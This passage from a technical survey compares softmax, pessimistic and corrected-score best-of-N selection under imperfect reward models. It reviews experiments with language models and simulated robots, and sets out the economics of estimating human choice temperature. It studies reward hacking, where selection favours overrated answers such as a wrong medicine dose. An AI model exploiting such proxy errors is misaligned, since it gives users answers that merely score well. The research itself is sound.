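| 2 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.99 (N = 2) | 0.94 (λ = 0.07) |

Softmax has a small advantage over best-of-2 in the last two rows, because λ can take any value while N has to be a whole number. A developer who knew e could instead correct the judge's estimate, which would reduce the error to almost zero.

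Halder and Pehlevan state in their abstract that an optimal temperature exists for any fixed number of candidates, but this is true only if the judge is wrong enough. A perfect judge gives the highest score to the guess closest to the right answer, so any noise makes the choice worse. Their formula for the best temperature is an approximation that holds at high temperatures. It implies that the best temperature is proportional to 1 − 2/N, where N is the number of candidates, so less noise is best for a smaller pool. With ten candidates, the best temperature is 80% of its value for a very large pool.

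The model also implies that the most accurate score is not always the best one for softmax selection. Suppose the guesses centre on 0, the right answer is 1 and w is ½. With a perfect judge, the selected guess averages ½, because the noise leaves it partway between the usual guess and the judge's estimate. A judge with an estimate of 2 would bring the average to 1 without increasing the variance.

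In tests with language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics problems from the standard GSM8K collection, and Mistral-7B-Instruct judged the answers. With a simple judge prompt, accuracy peaked at a limited number of candidates and an intermediate selection temperature. A more detailed prompt made the judge more accurate and lowered the best temperature. With a stronger reward model that checks each reasoning step, the error rate of top-score selection fell almost steadily as the number of candidates grew. Halder and Pehlevan describe these results as qualitative support for their theory.

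### Generation temperature

Language models have a separate temperature setting, which developers often adjust. It controls how randomly the model picks each next word, so it changes the base distribution before any scoring. Halder and Pehlevan stress that their result concerns the selection temperature, not this one.

Noise in selection makes overrated answers less likely to win, but noise in generation can have the opposite effect because it puts more rare answers, including overrated ones, into the pool. In the medicine example, the model gives answer A (the overrated one with the wrong dose) 10% of the time, and best-of-4 returns it 34% of the time. If we treat each answer as a single word, doubling the generation temperature replaces each base probability with its square root and rescales the total to 1. The model then gives A 19% of the time, and best-of-4 returns it 58% of the time.

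A developer who reports that "a higher temperature" reduced reward hacking has to say whether this was the selection temperature or the generation temperature. A lower generation temperature can also reduce reward hacking by keeping unusual answers out of the pool, but it also excludes unusually good ones.

### Robots with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of soft best-of-N outside language models. A neural network proposes 75 short sequences of movements for a simulated robot arm. A physics simulator predicts the result of each sequence over the next five steps and scores it, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The robot carries out the selected sequence, and the process repeats.

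The researchers introduced one of three errors into the scoring simulator: it underestimated how strongly the arm would respond to commands, overestimated it, or added random noise of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. They ran each of 20 tasks ten times at each of three difficulty levels, giving 600 episodes per setting. The main measure was safe completion, which requires the robot to finish the task without breaking any safety rule.

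They divided the scores by their typical spread within a pool to make values of λ comparable across errors, and tried λ = 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. The table compares top-score selection with the soft setting they highlight for each error.

| Planted error | λ | Safe completion, top-score | Safe completion, softmax | Violations, top-score | Violations, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
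| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 2 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. Softmax therefore roughly doubled the gain from selection under the first two errors. Selection helped little under the third error, with or without noise.

These gains are probably too high, because Khattar and colleagues chose the best λ using the same 60 cases on which they report the results. If all four values of λ were equally good, the highest measured rate of safe completion would exceed the true rate by about 2 percentage points on average. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 2.9 points, so neither gain of just over 4 points is convincing alone. The two gains together, and the lower rates of violations,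 make a real benefit more likely.

The best settings also added very little noise. At λ = 16, a candidate whose score is one standard deviation higher than another's is nine million times as likely to be chosen. A lead of a tenth of a standard deviation makes it only five times as likely. Softmax at this setting therefore mostly randomises between candidates with nearly equal scores. At λ = 0.5, where selection was much closer to random, most of the gain over the unselected robot disappeared.

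Surprisingly, softmax selection with a faulty simulator had a higher safe-completion rate than top-score selection with an accurate one, which reached 49.8%. This may be chance. But even an accurate simulator predicts only five steps ahead, so its score is still a proxy for finishing the whole task safely, and some noise might also help offset errors in that proxy.

Soft selection did not help in the hardest tasks involving simulated people when the simulator overestimated how strongly the arm would respond. Best-of-30 completed 82% of these episodes safely, and best-of-75 completed 70%. Soft best-of-75 at λ = 16 completed 68%, so drawing fewer candidates would have been the better remedy. Khattar and colleagues picked this group of tasks because it showed the decline clearly, and each figure comes from only 50 episodes.

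They also looked at unsafe actions that the faulty simulator had predicted to be safe. In one analysis with noisy object positions, they kept only candidates with no predicted violation and took the one with the highest task score. The number of decisions that led to unsafe actions rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A stricter safety filter would not have caught these actions, because the error was in the predictions the filter relied on.

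### Pessimistic selection

Inference-time pessimism, the capped rule that Huang and colleagues compared with best-of-N, is often presented as a correction of the score. It also chooses at random. An option's probability is

p₀(x) × max(0, û(x) − c) / b,

where b sets the amount of caution and c is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, the system draws N candidates and uses them to estimate c. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds c, and returns the first one it accepts.

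In the medicine example, the best setting is b = 0.34, which puts the threshold at zero. The rule then returns A 29% of the time and B 71% of the time, and never returns the useless answer C. Expected true utility is 0.62, compared with 0.52 for softmax at its best λ and 0.65 for the best quantilizer. Softmax needs a fairly high λ to suppress C, which also raises the odds of the overrated answer A against B. A linear weight can exclude C while giving A only 1.25 times as much weight as B, relative to their base probabilities.

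Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee for this rule, pessimism, doesn't get worse as N grows, and that the possible shortfall shrinks faster than it does for best-of-N as the scores improve. If ε is the root mean square error of the scores on ordinary outputs, the shortfall for best-of-N can be proportional to ε^(2/3) even at the best N, while the shortfall for pessimism is proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for pessimism. Huang and colleagues also note that no choice of λ gives softmax selection a general guarantee of a shortfall proportional to ε.

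The measured gains were smaller than this suggests. With the language model Phi-3-Mini, pessimism had higher average accuracy than best-of-8,192 in eight of twelve combinations of reward model and task, and was behind by less than one percentage point in the other four. Huang and colleagues expect best-of-N with a well-chosen N to be close to optimal on questions with a single correct answer, and suggest that the methods would differ more on tasks with finer grades of quality.

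Hsu and colleagues compared softmax with pessimism. They drew 4,096 answers per prompt on two mathematics collections, a set of multiple-choice questions and the AlpacaFarm preference test, then measured true utility for N between 1 and 1,024. All the methods improved at first, but as N grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically lost true utility while their scores kept rising. Pessimism avoided this loss but levelled off early and missed gains where the scores were reliable.

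The theory predicts this decline in soft best-of-N when λ is too high for the error in the scores. As the pool grows, the rule approaches softmax selection at that λ, which can itself be too sharp. A moderate λ that works for 20 candidates may therefore fail for 1,000.

Hsu and colleagues propose Best-of-Tails, whose weights fall between the exponential weights of softmax and the linear weights of pessimism. For a typical prompt, the weight is the square of a linear function of the score. The method is more cautious when the scores have heavy tails, which here means that many answers score close to the maximum, not that a few scores are enormous, as the term usually means.

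### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another form of pessimism corrects the scores instead of randomizing the choice. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network is less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest corrected score.

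Training the network requires prompts and the language model's own answers, but no labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The table gives accuracy.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
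| Score, N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty, N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the corrected score with N = 512 candidates beat the original score at its best N. Tuning N alone would not have achieved this, so the result is stronger evidence than the language-model tests of softmax provide. On the two harder collections, however, the corrected score at N = 512 was still worse than the original score at its best N. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked better there.

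In one example, a long answer to a question about laundry scored highest of 1,000 candidates, although it was wrong and did not follow the requested format. The penalty lowered it to 996th place. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th place to first. The penalty seems to work partly by favouring answers in the usual format, so it may help less where format is a poor guide to quality.

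It also cannot detect an error that the reward model makes on familiar answers. In the medicine example, the language model gives the wrong dose 10% of the time, so that answer would probably be familiar to a network trained on the language model's ordinary answers. Conversely, a correct answer with an original approach might get a large penalty.

The method still needs some labelled results to set the strength of the penalty. In a separate run on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% with 80% of the weight on the penalty. Accuracy was above 79% for all weights from 60% to 100%, so the setting need not be precise. But a developer with no labels for the tasks in BBH-Hard could not have known that using the score itself made results worse.

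### Weighting several scores

The errors of several imperfect scores may partly cancel when the scores are combined. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines scores in a weighted sum. One of the scores can be the log probability that the language model itself assigns to an answer. Softmax selection on this sum multiplies the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, which statisticians call a logarithmic opinion pool. The researchers choose the weights that give the highest expected true utility on 200 labelled questions.

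A weight can also be negative. In one test, a model answered multiple-choice science questions with the help of an artificial score whose accuracy the researchers controlled. When the score was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing on these questions, the best weight was below zero. A high score then counted against an answer, and the system was more accurate than it was without the score. Tuning λ as in HedgeTune could only lower λ to zero, which means ignoring the score.

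In a second test, four small language models scored one another's answers to GSM8K problems. The researchers compared sampling from the calibrated pool with always taking its top answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over pools of 20 to 200 candidates, on 1,119 questions not used for calibration.

| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Best-of-N, best of the original scores | Calibrated score, sampled | Calibrated score, top answer |
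|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Taking the top answer beat sampling for all four models, even though the researchers had chosen the weights to make sampling as accurate as possible. This result supports the Bayesian policy of correcting the estimate and then maximising, and is the closest thing to a direct test of it. The gain over ordinary best-of-N was at most 3.4 percentage points, with no gain when the strongest model wrote the answers.

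Sampling can be less accurate than taking the higher-scored answer. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the combined score's advantage for the right answer, in log odds, is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Taking the higher-scored answer is right 84% of the time, while sampling is right only 70% of the time. Multiplying the score by a large constant raises sampling's accuracy to nearly 84%, but only because sampling then almost always picks the higher-scored answer.

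Adding scores helps less when their errors are correlated. With four scores like this one, accuracy rises from 84% to 98% if the errors are independent, but only to 90% if their correlation is 0.5. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons would probably share many of their errors.

Khattar and colleagues tried this kind of calibration on their robots, with one weight for safety and one for progress, and kept softmax selection. For the two errors in the arm's response, they fitted the weights on three tasks and tested them on the other 57. When the simulator overestimated the response, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9%. When it underestimated the response, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero. Safe completion rose by about 2 points, but violations rose too, by 0.7 points,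 even though the researchers had fitted and tested the weights on the same tasks.

The fitted weights also changed how noisy the selection was. In the case that got worse, they were only about a third as large as the original weights after scaling, which made the selection considerably noisier. The result may therefore reflect too much noise as well as a poor balance between safety and progress. Three tasks were probably too few to find weights that suited the other tasks.

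### Noise and correction compared

None of these experiments compares tuned softmax, tuned N and corrected scores side by side. The table shows what each remedy needed and achieved in its own tests, so the gains are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Labels or true utilities needed | Gain in the tests | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with tuned λ (Khalaf and colleagues, Khattar and colleagues) | Enough to choose λ | About 10% with a planted error; 1 to 4 points for robots | Little or no gain over best-of-N with a well-chosen N |
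| Pessimistic sampling (Huang and colleagues) | Enough to choose b | Ahead of best-of-8,192 in 8 of 12 comparisons | Levels off early when scores are reliable |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers (Yu and colleagues) | None for training; some to set its weight | 3.3 points on GSM8K, each method at its best N | Worse than ignoring the score on harder tasks |
| Calibrated weights (Wang and colleagues) | 200 questions with known answers | Up to 3.4 points over best-of-N | Made robots less safe under one error |

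The ranking of methods can also depend on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* evaluates methods by win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that the selected answer wins, and proves that earlier approaches are suboptimal by this measure. But win rate does not reflect the size of a loss. A method whose answers are slightly better 99% of the time and disastrous 1% of the time has a win rate of 99%, but its expected true utility may be very low.

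In these tests, softmax worked well only after the researchers used true outcomes to choose λ. Noise is supposed to be usable without knowing where the errors are. A developer who had the same outcomes could also use them to choose N, fit weights, or estimate how true utility varies with the score and pick the candidate with the highest estimate. On the toy curve, the last method gets about 0.99, compared with 0.67 for the best softmax.

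Softmax still has one practical advantage when labels are scarce, because it has only one number to set, λ. A curve or a set of weights has more parameters, and the three robot tasks suggest that these may be estimated poorly from a small sample. But N is also a single number, and a smaller N takes less computation. The case for λ is strongest when a developer can't reduce N, such as when someone else supplies the candidates.

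## What choice data can and cannot reveal about temperature

Tuning λ requires a sample of true outcomes, which many developers lack. They usually have a record of people choosing between answers. Since people choose noisily, a developer might hope to estimate a temperature from those choices.

Under softmax choice, the log odds that raters choose answer A over answer B equal the inverse human temperature, β, times the gap in utility. If they choose A 73% of the time, this product is about 1. A gap of 1 with β = 1 fits the data, and so does a gap of 10 with β = 0.1. The choice rate alone therefore can't distinguish fairly careful raters who see a small difference between the answers from careless raters who see a large one.

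More comparisons of A and B don't help determine β. With 10,000 of them, a developer would know the product to within about 0.04, but β could still be any positive number. Economists say that such data identify the product but not its two factors.

If the softmax model is right, comparisons with other answers reveal the ratios of the gaps between answers. For example, if people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, whatever β is. The same percentages would imply a ratio of 1.9 with normal noise, and 1.65 with a uniform difference between the two noise terms. The order of the answers is the same in all three cases, but the relative distances between them depend on the assumed noise.

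Transport economists have the same problem when they estimate how commuters trade time against money. They usually say they set the scale of the noise to 1. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that this is another way of saying that the data determine only the product. Suppose a fitted model subtracts 0.05 from a route's utility for every minute and 0.25 for every dollar. Both figures mix preference with noise, but the noise cancels in their ratio, so a commuter would pay 20 cents to save a minute, or $12 an hour.

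### Ways to fix the scale

To separate β from utility, a researcher has to add information from outside the choices.

| Added information | What the researcher can then estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Known money payoffs | β per dollar | Utility is proportional to money |
| A fixed range for utility, such as 0 for the worst option and 1 for the best | β relative to that range | The range means the same for everyone |
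| Choices among the same options in two settings | The ratio of the two values of β | Utilities are the same in both settings |

If a person choosing between a bet that pays $3 on average and one that pays $2 picks the first 73% of the time, β is 1 per dollar. With payoffs in cents, β would be 0.01, so an estimate of β can't be interpreted without its unit. A person who sometimes takes the second bet because it is safer would look noisier than they are.

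An estimate of β made at one level of stakes may fail at another. Softmax with β = 1 predicts that a person will choose a bet worth $3 over one worth $2 73% of the time, but will choose $30 over $20 99.995% of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, doubt that noise stays constant as stakes rise, noting that people rarely make a 25-cent error when deciding about pennies but often do when deciding about hundreds of dollars. Under an alternative rule from Luce, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to a power of its payoff. With an exponent of 2.47, this rule gives 73% for both pairs of bets. It fitted better than softmax in an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt with payoffs from several dollars to several hundred, where choices were just as variable at high stakes. If people follow the power rule, a researcher who fits softmax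 will find a β ten times lower when the stakes are ten times higher.

Fixing the range of utility determines β, but only by convention. Suppose one rater picks the best answer over the worst 99% of the time and another does so 90% of the time. If we set utility to run from 0 to 1 for both, their values of β are 4.6 and 2.2. But the second rater may be equally careful and care less about the difference between the two answers.

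In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to test whether two sets of choices reflect the same preferences and differ only in noise. If so, each utility gap estimated from one set is the same multiple of the corresponding gap in the other. Researchers therefore fit a model with shared utilities and a single ratio between the two scales, then check whether separate models fit significantly better.

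Suppose raters with plenty of time choose the better answer in three pairs 73%, 88% and 95% of the time, and hurried raters do so 62%, 73% and 82% of the time. The log odds have fallen from 1, 2 and 3 to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so halving β explains all three changes. But the log odds would also halve if hurried raters cared half as much about every difference. If the last figure had fallen to 40%, no positive β could explain it, and the hurried raters would have to be judging by something else, such as length.

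### Noise or disagreement

The 73% may come entirely from differences between raters rather than from noise. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, notes that random utility can also describe people with different but stable preferences. If each rater compares A and B only once, we can't tell from the data whether every rater chooses A with a probability of 73% or 73% of raters always choose A.

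Asking the same people again can separate noisy choices from stable preferences. Raters who choose A with a probability of 73% each time would give the same answer twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), whereas raters with stable preferences would always repeat their answer. The second round has to come late enough that people don't remember what they said.

Repeated questions still don't reveal whether a rater with weak preferences is careless or nearly indifferent. If one rater's log odds are half of another's on every pair, either explanation fits. Several economists have tried to separate the two with models that give each person a random noise level as well as random preferences. Hess and Rose argue that this can't work because a model with correlated preferences already accounts for differences in noise. In their view, the models with random noise levels fit better only because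 they allow more flexible distributions. They accept methods that link noise to something measured, such as Swait and Louviere's, but warn that these can still confuse noise with differences in preference that the model leaves out.

### Which choices fit random utility

Softmax choice is a special case of random utility theory, which in its general form allows any distribution of noise, including noise correlated across options. The general form requires only that each choice follow a ranking drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

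Some choices violate even this requirement. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Then B is above A in 30% of rankings and C is above A in 30%, so at most 60% of rankings put anything above A. People must therefore choose A at least 40% of the time when all three options are available. If they choose A only 35% of the time, no distribution of rankings fits.

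Henry Block and Jacob Marschak derived the general conditions in 1960. For this example, one of their expressions is

1 − 0.70 − 0.70 + 0.35 = −0.05.

This expression represents the probability that A ranks last, so it can't be negative. In 1978, Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that choices fit some random utility model if and only if no such expression is negative, as Haile and colleagues explain. Softmax is much stricter, since it predicts from the two pairwise figures that people will choose A from the three options exactly 54% of the time.

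Data that pass Falmagne's test may fit more than one distribution of rankings. Suppose there are four answers: a correct formal one, a correct informal one, a wrong formal one and a wrong informal one. Everyone prefers correct answers to wrong ones. In one population, half the people always prefer formal answers and half always prefer informal ones. In another, half prefer the formal answer when both are correct but the informal one when both are wrong, and the other half do the reverse. The two populations choose in the same proportions from every set of these answers, yet they have no ranking in common. Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that a model can avoid this ambiguity only by excluding most rankings in advance, and that the fraction of rankings it can allow quickly approaches zero as the number of options grows.

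Lotteries provide more information because their probabilities can be used to measure utility. Suppose that the best of three prizes has a utility of 1, the worst has a utility of 0, and people differ in the utility u of the middle one. A person who maximises expected utility prefers the middle prize to a lottery with probability t of the best prize and 1 − t of the worst if u is above t. If 30% of people choose the lottery at t = 0.4 and 50% choose it at t = 0.5, then 20% have a u between those values. Varying t from 0 to 1 reveals the whole distribution of u. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices among lotteries identify the distribution of preferences for any finite number of prizes.

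Whether the result holds depends on the theory of preference. Lin proves that it also holds for a model in which people may give extra weight to disappointing outcomes. Under weighted expected utility, another common alternative, it holds with three prizes but fails with four or more.

The method also attributes all randomness to differences in preference. Suppose everyone has u = 0.5 but chooses by softmax with β = 10. Their choices would look almost exactly like those of people who choose without noise but whose values of u vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Lotteries therefore fix the scale of utility but don't separate noise from differences in preference unless people repeat their choices.

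### Fitting play in a game

Quantal response equilibrium, in which players respond to one another's noisy choices, is harder to test when the analyst can freely choose the noise distribution. Haile and colleagues prove that it can match any pattern of play in a single game, as long as players use every action some of the time. The errors must average zero, but they can be either independent with different distributions or correlated with the same distribution.

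In an example from Goeree and colleagues, a player chooses between option 1, which pays 1, and option 2, which pays 2. The player perceives the payoff of option 2 correctly. The error for option 1 is +2 with a probability of 90% and −18 with a probability of 10%, which averages zero. The player therefore sees option 1 as worth 3 in 90% of cases and chooses it, although it pays less. Changing the probabilities and the size of the negative error can produce any other percentage.

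If any play fits any payoffs, a researcher can't infer unknown payoffs from play in one game. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by setting the payoffs and assuming softmax noise, which lets them estimate λ. But a good fit may still be weak evidence. In one game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, with three actions per player, the first player almost never uses the second action once λ passes a threshold. By changing λ further, a researcher can match almost any split between the other two actions in which the third is at least as common as the first.

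Goeree and colleagues reply by restricting how people respond to payoffs instead of specifying the noise. Their regular quantal response has four requirements:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- Choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- An action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than those with lower ones.

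These requirements exclude most outcomes in some games. In a version of matching pennies, Row gets 9 for Up against Left, 1 for Down against Right, and −1 otherwise. Column gets 1 whenever Row gets −1, and −1 otherwise. Up is better for Row if Column plays Left more than one sixth of the time, and Right is better for Column if Row plays Up more than half the time. If Row played Up less than half the time, Column would play Left more than half the time. Up would then be better for Row, so playing it less than half the time would violate the fourth requirement. Row must therefore play Up at least half the time, and Column must play Left between one sixth and one half of the time. These ranges cover one sixth of the possible combinations of the two players' choice frequencies.

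Within this region, softmax can match every combination of choice frequencies if each player has a separate temperature. For example, if Row plays Up 75% of the time and Column plays Left a third of the time, Row's inverse temperature is 0.55 and Column's is 0.69. Estimating the two temperatures uses both observed frequencies, leaving no data to test the softmax formula itself.

The fourth requirement can also plausibly fail, for example when some options are harder to judge than others. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and people judge them with normally distributed errors whose variance is 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the others. People then choose the first option about 26% of the time and the second almost never. (Goeree and colleagues, who devised the example, report about half for the first option.) A softmax model fitted to these choices would wrongly rank the first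 option above the second. Comparing the options in pairs avoids the mistake here, because people choose the second option over the first 62% of the time.

Another kind of test, by Haile and colleagues, compares several games and assumes that the distribution of errors stays the same when the payoffs change. It ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs have risen. If quantal response holds, the player chooses the top action at least as often as before, and likewise the top two combined, the top three, and so on. The test can refute quantal response without specifying the noise, but players whose errors grow with the stakes might fail it even though they are responding noisily to payoffs. A later approach by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, also avoids choosing a formula for the noise, by predicting a set of possible outcomes instead of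 a single one.

### Learning rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants, expressed as a reward function, from what they do. This requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a person who always returns lost wallets may value honesty and plan well, value dishonesty and plan as badly as possible, or return wallets regardless of what they value.

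When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the description's length, and the planner that ignores rewards is probably simpler than any realistic account of human biases. Simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, so their argument covers only languages they consider reasonable.

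Choice data cannot determine the scale of β or, more seriously, its sign. The product β × gap stays the same if we multiply the gap by 10 and divide β by 10, or if we reverse the sign of both. A negative β describes people who tend to choose what is worse for them. Developers rule this out by assuming that people choose better options more often, which is Goeree and colleagues' fourth requirement. The assumption is reasonable for most everyday choices, but choice data cannot confirm it. It is wrong for some comparisons, such as when raters consistently prefer a confident answer that gives the wrong dose.

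Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong assumptions are harmless. They consider a learner with unlimited data that assumes softmax choice, and compare the reward function it learns with the true one. The two are guaranteed to rank all policies (rules for choosing an action in every situation) in the same order if the learner is wrong only about the temperature, but not if it makes any other kind of error.

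A weaker guarantee, that the learned reward function has the same best policies as the true one, covers more errors. It holds if people take every action at least some of the time and take the best actions most often. Suppose three answers have true utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and people choose them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The learner correctly ranks the first answer highest but reverses the other two. Best-of-N would then return the worst answer whenever the pool contains the second and third answers but not the first.

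A learner that assumes people always act optimally has no such protection. Errors about the person's situation, including how much they discount the future, can also do harm. Suppose someone can have 1 unit of reward now or 1 unit a step later, and values the later reward at 0.9 of its size, so they slightly prefer the reward now. A learner that knows β and the immediate reward but assumes a discount of 0.5 would infer from this weak preference that the later reward is 1.8. An AI that plans with this reward and the correct discount would value waiting at 1.62 and always wait. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the discount to cause small errors in the ranking, but their theorems cover only exact agreement.

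In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) estimate rewards and temperature together from play in two-player zero-sum games. They assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. Play at the softmax equilibrium determines only the weights divided by the temperature, so they fix the length of the weight vector at 1 to separate the two. For example, if the fitted ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the vector of ratios has length 0.5, so the temperature is 1/0.5 = 2 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8.

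The method works only if play is not uniformly random and the features affect play in sufficiently different ways. If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are still correct. In the example, if the true length were 5, the temperature would be 10 and the weights would be 3 and 4.

In simulations with 10,000 observations and a true temperature of 2, the average error in the weights was as follows.

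| Temperature | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimated, with length fixed at 1 | 0.12 |
| Assumed to be 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Assumed to be 1 | 0.50 |
| Assumed to be 4 | 1.04 |

Virk and colleagues conclude that researchers must estimate the temperature. But assuming a temperature of 1 halves every weight, which alone causes an error of 0.5, and assuming a temperature of 4 doubles every weight, which alone causes an error of 1. Nearly all of the error is therefore in the scale of the weights, not in their relative sizes. The method also requires the researcher to know the true length of the weight vector, so it replaces one unknown scale with another.

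### How human temperature affects selection

An error in the scale of a learned score can change how an AI system chooses. Suppose raters with utility u choose by softmax with inverse temperature β, and a developer fits a reward model on the assumption that β = 1. With enough data, the scores equal βu, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. If the system then selects answers by softmax with inverse temperature λ, it weights each answer's base probability by exp(λβu). The noise in the selection therefore depends on λβ, although the developer sets only λ.

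In the opening example, a selector with λ = 1 and equal base probabilities therefore returns B 27% of the time, as the raters do. If A is better for everyone, this wastes information. The 10,000 ratings together leave almost no doubt that A is better, but the softmax selector is still wrong as often as a single rater.

If the raters disagree instead, and users disagree in the same proportions, then with λ = 1 the share of users who get each answer matches the share who prefer it. But the draw doesn't depend on who is asking, so only 61% of users get the answer they prefer. Always returning A would satisfy 73%.

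The next table shows what happens if the developer assumes a different β. The true gap and the true β are both 1.

| Assumed β | Gap in scores | A under top-score selection | A under softmax, λ = 1 | A under softmax, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 62% | 92% |

A wrong β doesn't affect top-score selection, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. It does make softmax selection sharper or noisier than the developer intended, because softmax depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Armstrong and Mindermann call a change of scale unproblematic because it preserves the order of preferences, but their conclusion holds for a system that maximises the learned reward, not for one that samples from it.

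A developer who tunes λ on true outcomes doesn't need to know β, because the tuning finds the best value of the product λβ. But the tuned λ applies only to that reward model. If a new group of raters is twice as consistent and the developer retrains the model on their choices, the scores spread out by a factor of two, and the old λ makes selection twice as sharp. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation across a fixed set of ordinary answers removes this effect, because β multiplies both the scores and their standard deviation. This again fixes the range of utility, and it makes λ comparable between reward models only if the differences in quality among those answers matter equally in each case.

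Assuming the wrong human temperature can change which answer top-score selection picks if the true temperature varies between answers. Suppose raters compare two answers with the same reference answer, which has a utility of 0. The first has a true utility of 1 and comes from a topic where β = 1. The second has a true utility of 0.8 and comes from a topic where raters are more consistent and β = 2. A model fitted with β = 1 for both gives them scores of 1 and 1.6, so top-score selection picks the worse answer. Skalse and Abate's guarantee allows for a wrong temperature, but it doesn't cover this case because it requires the true temperature to be the same in every situation.

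The same problem arises when a developer adds scores from separate groups of raters. Suppose one answer has a true helpfulness of 0.5 and a true safety of 1, another has 0.9 and 0.4, and the two qualities should count equally. The first answer is better, with a total of 1.5 against 1.3. If β is 2 for the helpfulness raters and 1 for the safety raters, the summed scores are 2.0 and 2.2, and top-score selection picks the second answer. Helpfulness gets twice the weight of safety only because its raters were more consistent.

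## Experiments that estimate temperature

When an experimenter sets the payoffs in money, a researcher can estimate β, the inverse of the human's temperature, from choices alone. Game theorists usually write β as λ. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the β that makes the observed choices most probable.

Suppose a person makes 20 choices, each between two bets whose average payoffs take some effort to work out. The better bet pays $1 more on average in ten of the choices and $2 more in the other ten. The person picks it 7 times out of 10 when the gap is $1 and 9 times out of 10 when the gap is $2. Under softmax choice, the chance of picking a bet that pays d dollars more is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), and multiplying the chances of all 20 choices gives the probability of the data.

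| β per dollar | Better bet, $1 gap | Better bet, $2 gap | Probability of the data, relative to the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 38% |
| 1.01 | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 13% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.97% | 0.002% |

The most probable β can also be found without a table, because it is the value at which softmax predicts the person's actual gain. By choosing the better bets, the person gained 7 × $1 + 9 × $2 = $25 out of a possible $30, and softmax predicts a gain of $25 when β is 1.01 per dollar. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, prove that the same equality holds for one method of fitting games.

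The standard error is 1/√(Σ d²p(1 − p)), where p is the fitted probability of choosing the better bet and the sum is over the choices. With these twenty choices it is 0.41, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8, which is so wide that it barely distinguishes a careful person from a careless one.

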